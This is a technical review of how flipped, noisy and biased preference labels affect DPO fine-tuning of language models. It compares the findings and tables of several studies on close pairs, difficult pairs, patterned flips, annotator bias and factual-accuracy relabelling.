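| Mistral-7B | 1.2 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 5.1 |

Training on ties made Llama-3-8B worse than it was before DPO, much as random labels did to the T5 models. Mistral-7B improved slightly, but its unadjusted win count rose from about 10 in 805 prompts to 16 or 19, too few to show that it learned anything useful. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal quality, so one response may have been better in some of these pairs.

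He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a different conclusion about close pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score candidate answers from 0 to 9, then built three datasets of similar size, with score gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. They used DPO to train an existing instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each dataset.

Score gaps of 2 or 3 worked best. The average score across the benchmarks was 1.29 points lower with gaps of 1 and 5.42 points lower with gaps of 4 or more. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the drops were 0.2 and 11.8 points, respectively. He and colleagues report similar results with different prompts and a different scoring model.

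The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Half of UltraFeedback's score gaps are small, so the widest of Pang and colleagues' three groups probably includes many gaps of about 2 or 3, which He and colleagues would call moderate. If so, both studies found that moderate gaps work better than small ones, and only He and colleagues tested very wide gaps separately. He and colleagues suggest that very wide gaps make the task too simple and lead to overfitting. Their starting model was also relatively strong, so it may have had little to learn from rejected answers with obvious faults.

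In experiments by He and colleagues, the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the size of the gap. When they held the distribution of gaps fixed, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points better than pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. When they improved a dataset of 14,000 pairs in steps, selecting moderate gaps added 0.45 points, and then selecting higher-scoring answers added another 1.36. A developer who ranks answers by a factual score also has to choose a minimum gap, but these results suggest that the quality of the chosen answer deserves at least as much attention.

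### Wrong labels, little information or difficulty

Close pairs could do harm because their labels are often wrong. They could also be merely uninformative and take the place of better pairs in the dataset. Or their labels could be right but depend on distinctions that the model can't yet learn. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Wrong labels are certainly part of the problem with close pairs. In the T5 experiments, filtering out close pairs helped when the flips were concentrated there. These labels are also hard to repair. Luo and colleagues proved that recovering every flip from one annotation per pair requires true reward gaps on the order of log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, log n is 9.9, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of that size gives the worse answer about a one in 20,000 chance of winning an honest comparison. With much smaller gaps,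 some honest labels will go to the worse answer and look just like flips.

If unreliable labels are the problem, a loss that doesn't compare the two answers should be less sensitive to them. Pang and colleagues tried this with MixDPO. They sorted UltraFeedback by score gap and trained first on the pairs with wider gaps, using DPO. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they switched to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, which raises its probability and ignores the rejected one. Mislabeling a close pair then does little harm, because the model imitates an answer of about the same quality either way.

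On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO. When the researchers swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, MixDPO's win rate fell to 8.7%, so the benefit depended on which pairs got the supervised loss. But on ArenaHard, MixDPO scored lower than DPO (16.6% versus 20.4%). MixDPO also changes the order of the data, so its results can't isolate the effect of unreliable labels.

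Pang and colleagues point to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both drop. Similar answers share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. This could make close pairs harmful even when their labels are right. However, in Pang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, four methods others had designed to prevent displacement all scored below plain DPO. Either displacement was not the main problem, or the methods had other drawbacks.

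The second explanation is that close pairs carry too little information, even if they do no harm. If the better answer wins with probability 0.55, labels favor it by a net 10%, compared with 90% if it wins with probability 0.95. At the start of training, the clearer pair therefore pushes the model toward the better answer nine times as strongly on average. In the three-way split by Pang and colleagues, each sample had 5,000 pairs, so the sample of close pairs would have produced a worse model even if none of them did any damage. The same applies to the three datasets in the study by He and colleagues. To show harm, an experiment would have to add close pairs to a fixed set of pairs with wider gaps and find that the model got worse.

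Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ran an experiment of this type but selected pairs by difficulty instead of score gap. They trained six models with DPO on random halves of the data and measured each pair's loss under the models not trained on it. A high loss means the models' margins tend to contradict the label. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

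When training moved from easy pairs to difficult ones, the win rate rose at first and then fell once the difficult pairs were introduced. Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback in random order worked about as well as stopping the ordered training before the difficult half, so the improvement came more from leaving out the difficult pairs than from the ordering. On Mistral-7B, using only the easier half raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1%.

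Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are beyond what the model can learn. Their best evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on 64% of the data, the 7-billion one on 71% and the 14-billion one on 81%, so a larger model benefited from pairs that made a smaller one worse.

The evidence against wrong labels as the explanation is weaker. Performance still dropped when the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs were reversed, but reversing a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, which would still be a serious problem, reversing every label in the group would make 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that a reward model disagreed with gave a small gain on UltraFeedback, from 15.1% to 15.4% on Mistral-7B. This is a better test,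 though it depends on the reward model being right about close pairs.

The result for model size has another possible explanation. Larger models may be better at ranking pairs by difficulty, so that the wrong labels collect in a smaller group at the end of the ranking. The best share should then rise with model size even if wrong labels caused all the harm.

The printed examples suggest that the difficult pairs include both hard tasks with correct labels and mislabeled pairs. At the 60% point of the difficulty ranking, where performance began to fall, the labels are correct, but the tasks include adding large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three most difficult pairs look mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the rejected answer only adds punctuation, while the chosen answer adds a long description of a ferry route.

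Difficult pairs can have wide score gaps. Gao, Li and colleagues divided their pairs into three levels of difficulty and found that the score gaps overlapped heavily between levels. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between score gap and difficulty on UltraFeedback. Both findings can be true, since a correlation across tens of thousands of pairs still leaves many exceptions. For example, a correct sum and an incorrect one differ widely in quality, but the pair is difficult for a model that can't add. Filtering by loss would remove that pair, even though filtering by score gap would keep it.

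The benefit of removing difficult pairs is uncertain. Pang and colleagues tested the same method on Llama-3-8B with a different judge, and its length-adjusted win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%. Its unadjusted win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, so longer answers may account for much of the apparent gain. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer answers.

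Removing difficult pairs can also make the model worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

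## Flips on clear-cut pairs and flips that follow a pattern

On real data, nobody can be certain that a difficult pair has a wrong label, because the true preference is unknown. Luo and colleagues therefore simulated preference data from a known preference, so they could choose which labels to reverse and measure how far the result of training was from the true preference.

### A simulation with a known answer

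In the simulations, each pair is a list of 10 or 50 numbers that describe how its two answers differ. The true preference is a vector with one weight per number, and the weighted sum is the pair's true margin, d. A positive d means the first answer is better, and an honest annotator picks the first answer with probability σ(d). For a linear model like this, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the labels and estimates the true vector.

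The overall error is the distance between the estimate and the true vector, divided by the true vector's length. The direction error is the angle between the two vectors, in radians. A vector's direction determines which answer the model ranks higher, and its length determines the size of the margins.

Each dataset had 2,000 or 8,000 pairs, and Luo and colleagues ran every setting 100 times. They tuned each method using validation pairs with correct labels, which most developers don't have. The table gives averages over the flip rates in each row.

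| Flipped labels | Overall error, DPO | Overall error, rDPO | Overall error, true labels | Direction error, DPO | Direction error, rDPO | Direction error, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–40% | 0.632 | 0.406 | 0.162 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.150 |
| Patterned, 10–40% | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.167 | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.153 |
| Clear-cut pairs only, 5–10% | – | – | – | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.078 |

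With random flips, rDPO cut the overall error from 0.632 to 0.406 by restoring the scale of the preference, but it left the direction error at 0.383 radians. An estimate with exactly the right scale and the same direction error would have an overall error of 0.38, so direction accounts for nearly all of the remaining error.

This is what one would expect, because rDPO scales up the scatter along with the signal. If scatter were the only problem, the direction error should grow as 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. That factor averages 2.6 over the four flip rates, and 2.6 × 0.150 is 0.39, almost exactly the measured value. More data would therefore reduce the error. (With symmetrically spread features, an angle of 0.383 puts about 12% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the model trained on true labels.)

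rDPO did harm when there was nothing to correct. With no flips, its overall error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO, because it still assumed a positive flip rate.

### Flips tied to an irrelevant feature

For the patterned flips, Luo and colleagues made the chance of a flip depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. A pair one standard deviation higher on this feature was about seven times as likely to be picked for flipping. DPO's direction error rose to 0.591, or 34 degrees, and rDPO again made no difference.

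The random and patterned rows are closely comparable because they use the same dataset sizes, signal strengths and flip rates, and their errors with true labels nearly match. But the random flips were tested on features with a bell-shaped distribution, and the patterned flips on skewed features. When Luo and colleagues tried patterned flips on bell-shaped features, the methods behaved much as they did under random flips. They don't report results for random flips on skewed features, which might also raise the direction error somewhat. So the increase from 0.383 to 0.591 comes from the pattern and the skew together.

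When flips are concentrated on pairs where the irrelevant feature is high, the model can learn to use that feature. This happens if the correct labels on those pairs are skewed toward the first or the second answer, because reversing them makes the feature look as if it predicts the preference. If the correct labels favor each answer equally often, the reversals cancel out.

The next table compares DPO's direction error under patterned flips with the error that scatter alone would produce.

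| Flip rate | Expected from scatter alone | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.191 | 0.277 | 0.278 |
| 20% | 0.255 | 0.424 | 0.427 |
| 30% | 0.383 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 1.016 | 1.016 |

More data would remove only the part of the error that comes from random variation. At 40% flips, none of the methods Luo and colleagues tried recovered the true direction.

### Flips on clear-cut pairs

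A misclick or an interface fault can also flip the label on an easy pair. To imitate this, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction, where an honest annotator picks the worse answer at most 3% of the time. With these flips, DPO's direction error was 0.150, about twice the 0.078 with true labels.

The fair comparison for this 0.150 is the true-label result in the same row. Its difference from the 0.383 for random flips does not show that clear-cut flips are milder, because the clear-cut simulations had lower flip rates and much wider margins, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1 to 2.5. Luo and colleagues did not run random flips under these conditions.

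The standard large-sample formula for logistic regression can fill the gap. The table averages its results over flip rates of 5% and 10%.

| Pairs with flipped labels | Direction error, formula | Direction error, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| Only pairs with a margin below 1 | 0.08 | – |
| Any pair, at random | 0.11 | – |
| Only pairs with a margin of 3.5 or more | 0.15 | 0.150 |

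The formula reproduces both simulated values, so its other two rows are probably about right. By this estimate, flips on clear-cut pairs add about twice as much direction error as the same number of random flips. Flips on close pairs add almost none, because the labels on those pairs are already not far from coin tosses. At a 10% flip rate, reversing half of the labels on pairs with a margin below 1 does the model little harm. A flip on a clear-cut pair pushes the fit strongly against the true direction. It also makes the loss on that pair very large, and the fit reduces that loss by shrinking the whole vector, to less than half its true length according to the formula.

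This result comes from a linear model with symmetrical features and may not carry over to win rates. In the T5 experiments, win rates did not differ significantly between random flips and flips on close pairs.

### What one label can reveal

Whether a developer can repair a flip also depends on the margin. Suppose the developer knows a pair's true margin d exactly and has to decide whether its only label was flipped. An unflipped label names the better answer with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped label names it with probability 1 − σ(|d|). If the label is equally likely to be flipped or unflipped, the best rule is to call it flipped whenever it names the worse answer.

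The rule fails if an honest annotator picked the worse answer. It also fails if the annotator picked the worse answer and a flip then turned the label into the right one. In either case, the chance of failure is the chance that the annotator picked the worse answer:

error = 1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Luo and colleagues proved that no method can do better from a single label. The error is 38% at d = 0.5 and 5% at d = 3.

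Assuming equal odds overstates the chance of a flip, since most labels are not flipped. If the flip rate is e, the odds that a label naming the worse answer was flipped are exp(|d|) × e/(1 − e). The table gives the corresponding probabilities.

| True margin | Error with equal odds | Chance that a contradicted label was flipped, 10% flips | Same, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% | 29% |
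| 1 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% | 97% |

A label that names the worse answer is probably not flipped if the margin is below 1.39 at a 20% flip rate, or below 2.20 at a 10% flip rate. Below these limits, even someone who knew the true preference should not change the label.

Once the model has learned the true margins, a flipped label on a clear-cut pair has a larger gradient weight than one on a close pair (0.95 at a margin of 3, compared with 0.62 at 0.5). Flips on clear-cut pairs do more damage but can be detected, unlike flips on close pairs, which do little harm in the linear model.

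### Weighting each label by its reliability

Luo and colleagues based their method, RW-DPO, on this asymmetry. It gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the label matches the true preference. At w = 1, the model trains on the pair as in ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5, the pair has no effect, and at w = 0, the model trains on it with the label reversed.

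Unconstrained weights could discount any label, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's margin contradicts the label by a large amount relative to the typical spread of margins. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model.

In the clear-cut simulations, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels, and its direction error was 0.092, fairly close to the 0.078 with true labels. It caught 70% of the flips when they could fall on any pair with a margin of at least 1.5, and 98% when the margin had to be at least 4.5. It helped much less with patterned flips, lowering the average direction error only from 0.591 to 0.566.

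RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit, so if that fit has already learned the wrong preferences, the wrong labels appear correct. Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which annotators mislabel exactly those pairs where the true preference and some other rule disagree. The labels then consistently follow the other rule, so DPO learns that rule and RW-DPO corrects little.

On a real language model, RW-DPO found far fewer flips. With 10 to 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped at random, it flagged about 30% of the flips, along with 11 to 13% of the other labels. Injected flips made up 24% of the flagged labels at a 10% flip rate and 50% at a 30% rate, though some of the other flagged labels may have been natural errors. Because the flags were so uncertain, the chosen settings did not allow full reversals. The weight of a suspect pair could fall to about 0.54, which removes most of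 its influence.

RW-DPO still had a win rate of about 54% against clean-label DPO, but finding flips may not be the reason. PLC-DPO, which sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied, had nearly the same win rate, yet the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs was no better than chance: 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates. For RW-DPO the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%. Both methods also beat clean-label DPO when no flips were injected. They may help mainly by training less strongly on pairs whose labels contradict the model's preferences, whether or not those labels are wrong.

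However, Luo and colleagues computed PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished model, which could have memorized some flips. Cho and colleagues had found clearly higher flip weights on flipped pairs in their own test.

### Learning the pattern of the flips

The limit on detection applies to a single label considered alone. If flips follow a pattern, a model can pool evidence from many similar pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, proposes a method of this kind called FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO).

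FA-DPO uses logistic regression to estimate each pair's flip probability from three kinds of features: the lengths of the answers, the probabilities the language model assigns to them, and the rewards implied by DPO. For each kind, it uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. The estimated flip probability replaces the single flip rate in the formula for the reported probability. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, training alternates between updating the logistic regression and updating the language model. If a pair's estimated flip probability is above 0.5, training on it pushes the language model away from the pair's label.

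To test the method, the researchers set up another logistic model with random starting weights and reversed every label that the model gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. They adjusted the model until the target share of labels met this threshold. As a result, every label was wrong in some regions of the data and none was wrong elsewhere.

In these experiments, Pythia-1B was trained on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected answers, and its preference accuracy was measured on unflipped test pairs. The "pattern learned" columns show the accuracy DPO would have if it ranked pairs in the flipped regions exactly backwards and otherwise did as well as with no flips.

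| Flip rate | HH_Golden, pattern learned | DPO | FA-DPO | UltraFeedback, pattern learned | DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98.9 | 99.6 | – | 68.2 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 89.1 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 79.3 | 83.5 | 98.1 | 60.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 69.6 | 73.3 | 99.0 | 57.3 | 55.4 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 59.8 | 58.6 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 |

DPO's accuracy stays within five points of the prediction throughout, so the model seems to have learned the flips as thoroughly as the correct labels. (On UltraFeedback, the 0% run used the full training set, while the other runs left out pairs with a score gap of 0.5 or less.) rDPO did not correct for the pattern, scoring 56.8% on HH_Golden and 47.7% on UltraFeedback at 40% flips.

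The win rate against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, changed less consistently as more labels were flipped. On HH_Golden, DPO's win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1% with only 10% of labels flipped, even though accuracy was still 93.5%. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 67.0% to 56.4% at 20% flips but was back at 64.4% at 40%, where accuracy was barely above chance. FA-DPO's win rate stayed between 78.6% and 88.9% on HH_Golden and between 66.9% and 69.8% on UltraFeedback.

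DPO also lost accuracy on larger models when the flip rate on UltraFeedback rose from 20% to 40%. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 65.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.4% to 62.1% on Mistral-7B. FA-DPO's accuracy stayed at 78 to 79% on both.

These tests suit FA-DPO well. The researchers limited its flip model to length features so that it could not exactly match the process that created the flips, but both are logistic models. The flips also have a sharp boundary, whereas real annotators are unlikely to be wrong about every pair of a certain length.

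The theory behind FA-DPO is also somewhat circular. The method learns the true preference if the flip probabilities are right, and it learns the flip probabilities if the preference is right. In practice, it relies on a warm-up to start this process. With 20% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it.

Yang and colleagues found that flips deliberately chosen to mislead training generally move DPO further from its clean-label result than random flips do at the same rate.

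### Annotators who lean toward one kind of answer

FA-DPO's features don't depend on the order of the two answers, so it can learn that annotators often err on pairs with very different lengths, but not that they err in favor of the longer answer. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies this second kind of error, in which annotators favor answers with a particular attribute. An annotator's bias adds a fixed amount to the margin of any answer with the attribute, so a bias of 1.0 raises the probability of preferring that answer from 50% to 73%.

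They added such biases to UltraFeedback by signing each answer with a name that signalled gender and race. Simulated annotators favored one group on each attribute by about 1.0 on average. Before DPO, the models signed with names from each group about equally often. After DPO, both a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used a favored name with probability 0.96 to 0.99.

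A moderate bias in the labels can produce such a lopsided model because DPO divides rewards by β. At β = 0.1, a model that fully learned a bias of 1.0 as a reward would multiply the odds of a favored name by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds of the favored gender on the Qwen model rose to about 27 to 1, so training had produced only part of this shift.

The effect was smaller with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues trained the same two models on MultiPref, where annotators tend to prefer longer answers. DPO lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens on the Qwen model and from 310 to 378 on the Llama model. The annotators favored Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO raised its use by no more than the variation between runs. The strength of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it will appear in the answers.

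Ferrara and colleagues' remedy, BA-DPO, estimates the annotator's bias along with the preference. When the bias already explains why an answer won, the model learns less from the pair. The method removed 81 to 95% of the shift toward the favored names and about half of the added length. It works only for attributes the developer names in advance. When the researchers named only one of the two signature attributes, the other bias stayed in the model.

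They also proved that votes alone can't show how much of a shared preference is bias. If every annotator favors longer answers to the same degree, the labels look exactly as they would if longer answers really were better by that amount, so collecting more votes from the same annotators doesn't help. The developer has to decide what the attribute is worth or find judgments from people known not to share the bias.

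## Preference data that favors false answers

Factual errors are easier to correct than a shared taste for long answers, because a developer can check a claim without relying on annotators' votes. When the goal is accuracy, a pair with a false chosen answer and a true rejected one has a flipped label, even if the annotator sincerely preferred the false answer.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer finds pairs that favor the false answer and reverses them. They give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where an annotator may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), reverses the wrong pairs and also changes the loss. They also tested the reversal separately, so the study is useful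 evidence about flipped labels.

### Whether preferences favor falsehoods

Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how often the original labels favored a false answer over a true one, and the other evidence is indirect. *FLAME* (2024) found that ordinary preference training often makes models state more falsehoods, and attributes this partly to rewards that favor longer, more detailed answers. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong.

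A general human taste for pleasing falsehoods probably doesn't fully explain why preference data favors false answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how much three human preference datasets favor answers that validate the user. Chosen answers were only slightly more validating than rejected ones overall, and they were often more validating where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user's claim was true. Two of the datasets often rewarded validation, while the third often penalized it.

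People supplied few of the labels that Chaduvula and colleagues used. Their pairs come from the Skywork collection, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from seven public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). Of its roughly 82,000 pairs, a reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73%, people 17% and GPT-4 10%. Mathematics problems make up 36% of the collection, and for these the chosen and rejected answers are the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest among five generated answers. A false chosen answer to a mathematics problem therefore shows that a reward model missed a mistake, not that confident prose persuaded an annotator.

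The Skywork labels lean toward certain styles. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 of the pairs. When only one answer used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Such a preference produces a factual flip only when the answer in the favored style is also the less accurate one, so the resulting flips would be systematic rather than random.

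### Building the 45,000 pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark every answer as true or false. They told it to mark an answer false if it contained any error or unverifiable claim, was vague, or left out a critical fact, so some of the "false" answers are merely incomplete.

Judging an answer as a whole is also less precise than checking each claim. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask-DPO* that answers with false statements usually contain true ones too, so training on whole answers penalizes some true sentences and rewards some false ones.

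The researchers then had a language model rewrite correct answers so that each contained two or three subtle errors. They merged these synthetic answers with the original data and sampled the pairs to balance the combinations of true and false answers. Finally, they swapped the labels wherever the chosen answer was false and the rejected one true. (They call this step "label flipping", although its purpose is to repair flipped labels.)

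| Chosen answer / rejected answer, after the swap | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True / false | 20,000 | 44% |
| True / true | 15,000 | 33% |
| False / false | 10,000 | 22% |

The researchers don't report how many pairs they reversed. All of the reversed pairs must be among the 20,000 true/false pairs, so they make up at most 44% of the dataset. The researchers balanced the data before the swap. If this produced equal numbers of correctly and wrongly ordered pairs, they reversed 10,000, a flip rate of 22% for the whole dataset and 50% for the true/false pairs. In that case, the original labels would have carried no information about accuracy.

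That split is a guess, but it shows why the flip rate for a whole dataset can understate the problem. The other 25,000 pairs are tied on truth, and their labels reflect other qualities.

The paper also doesn't report how many of the final pairs contain a synthetic answer, or whether those answers were originally labeled chosen or rejected. If some were labeled chosen, the researchers introduced some of the errors they later corrected. Either way, results from the balanced mixture can't show how much a developer would gain by reversing the wrong pairs in an ordinary dataset.

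### Reversing the wrong pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues trained instruction-tuned open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for three passes, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers to held-out prompts for factual accuracy, from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests the test had 500 prompts.

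They ran standard DPO on five of the models before and after reversing the wrong pairs. This is the closest thing in the paper to a controlled test of flipped factual labels. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original labels | DPO, wrong pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
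| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Average | 20.2 | 20.0 | 16.3 |

Reversing the wrong pairs lowered the rate on all five models, by 3.7 points on average. With 500 prompts, the difference between two rates near 30% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the drops on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drops on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-7B. Because the rate fell on every model, the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

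DPO with the original labels left four of these five models less accurate than before training. It also made Gemma-2-2B worse, raising its rate from 9.8% to 14.2%, but it improved Llama-3.2-1B, lowering the rate from 43.2% to 40.0%.

After the reversal, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B finished within a point of where they had been before DPO. The wrong labels therefore seem to account for most of the damage on these models, but DPO with corrected labels did little to improve their accuracy. Only Qwen2.5-14B clearly improved, finishing well below its starting rate.

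One possible reason is that some of the true answers contained facts the models hadn't learned. *FLAME* found that training on more accurate answers, with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, probably because those answers contain information that is new to the model. Most of the Skywork answers came from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, which presumably learned more facts than an 8-billion-parameter model, and reversing labels can't remove that gap.

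The starting rate of 42.4% for Qwen3-8B looks wrong. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, the same untrained model had a rate of 1.7%, slightly better than the older Qwen2-7B. Something other than factual errors probably lowered its scores on the held-out prompts, perhaps the long reasoning it writes before answering. The paper's headline result, a fivefold reduction from 42.4% to 8.4% with F-DPO, comes from this model.

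A more general weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. If it consistently mistakes a false claim for a true one, training moves the model toward that claim, and GPT-4o-mini then gives the trained model a high score for repeating it. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its assessments with human ones on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. That is good agreement overall, but the labels and scores could still share errors.

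The factuality scores also reflect more than whether an answer is true. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a guide to bypassing an agency's encryption. The DPO model goes along with the request and gets a factuality score of 1, while the F-DPO model declines and gets a 9. Skywork includes 6,709 pairs built from adversarial safety prompts, so some of the measured drop in hallucination could come from models refusing more often.

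The experiment can't be placed on the curves for random flips either, because it has only two conditions and an unknown number of wrong labels. To show how accuracy depends on the flip rate, the researchers would have had to reverse the wrong pairs in stages.

### The added margin for factual accuracy

The other half of F-DPO makes the loss harder to satisfy on true/false pairs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the shift in log-probability before multiplying by β. In terms of the margin m, which already includes β, the loss on a true/false pair becomes

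F-DPO loss = −log σ(m − βλ)

The true/true and false/false pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. According to *BSO* (2026), the earlier method SafeDPO uses the same swap and margin for safe and unsafe answers. SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic that was not derived from the training objective. It is subtracted after multiplying by β, so the margin's effect doesn't depend on β.

In F-DPO, the effect does depend on β, which the paper doesn't report. A common value is 0.1, the default in the training library EasyDeL and the setting in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025). Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, so at β = 0.1 the loss subtracts 10 from the margin m, and the weight of a training step is σ(10 − m) instead of σ(−m).

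| Shift in log-probability toward the chosen answer | Margin m | Weight, DPO | Weight, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 130 | 13 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A pair has almost no influence under DPO once its margin reaches 5, but a true/false pair still has nearly full weight at that margin under F-DPO. Its weight falls to one half only at a margin of 10, so it is practically constant for most of training.

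This also shifts weight toward true/false pairs. At the start of training, they receive 44% of the total weight under DPO and 62% under F-DPO. If every margin in the dataset reached 3, their share under F-DPO would be 94%.

The calculation is sensitive to β. At β = 0.01, the loss subtracts only 1, and the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.12 as the margin grows to 3.

F-DPO would treat a wrong factual label the same way as a correct one. Suppose GPT-4o-mini marks a false answer as true and the true one as false. Under DPO, the push toward the false answer fades as the model learns it. Under F-DPO at β = 0.1, the push would continue at full strength until the model had shifted the log-probability by about 100. This is an untested inference from the formula, since Chaduvula and colleagues did not inject errors into the factual labels.

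The consequences would depend on how the errors are distributed. Correct labels don't lose weight under F-DPO either, so a flipped label no longer gains twenty times the weight of a correct one. If 20% of the labels on similar pairs were wrong at random, the best margin would be 11.1, compared with 1.39 under DPO. Scattered errors might therefore do less harm than under DPO, at least in a model that learns features shared across pairs instead of memorizing each one.

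But if GPT-4o-mini labeled 60% of the pairs on some topic backwards, the penalty would move the best margin for the true answer from −0.41 under DPO to −9.3. The model would then prefer the false answer with near certainty, even though only a narrow majority of the labels were wrong.

Complete reversals may be rare, because GPT-4o-mini marks each answer separately. If it made independent errors on 10% of answers, it would get both marks wrong in only 1% of pairs with one true and one false answer. In another 18%, it would get one mark wrong, and F-DPO would treat the pair as a tie and keep the original preference. A more common fault would be marking one answer false in a pair where both are true, perhaps because the answer is vague. This would happen in 18% of such pairs, and training would then push against a true answer at full strength.

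### Reversing pairs compared with ignoring them

Chaduvula and colleagues also ran F-DPO without the swap, and they describe the result as evidence that the margin makes training robust to noisy labels. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the loss in effect deletes every wrong pair. Like the swap, this relies on knowing which pairs are wrong. When the chosen answer is false and the rejected one true, the penalty changes sign and adds 10 to the margin at β = 0.1, so the pair's weight at the start of training is only about 0.00005.

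The comparison is still informative, because it sets deleting the wrong pairs against reversing them. The table again gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | F-DPO, wrong pairs left in place | F-DPO, wrong pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Average | 13.1 | 7.9 |

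Reversal did better on all five models. (In the column without reversal, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have identical hallucination rates, factuality scores and win rates, which looks like a copying error.) On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, Yeh and Li found that reversing the suspect pairs did far more harm than removing them. Many of those pairs may have had no good answer to reverse toward. In the dataset used for the five models, each reversed pair gives the model an answer to learn from that GPT-4o-mini marked as true.

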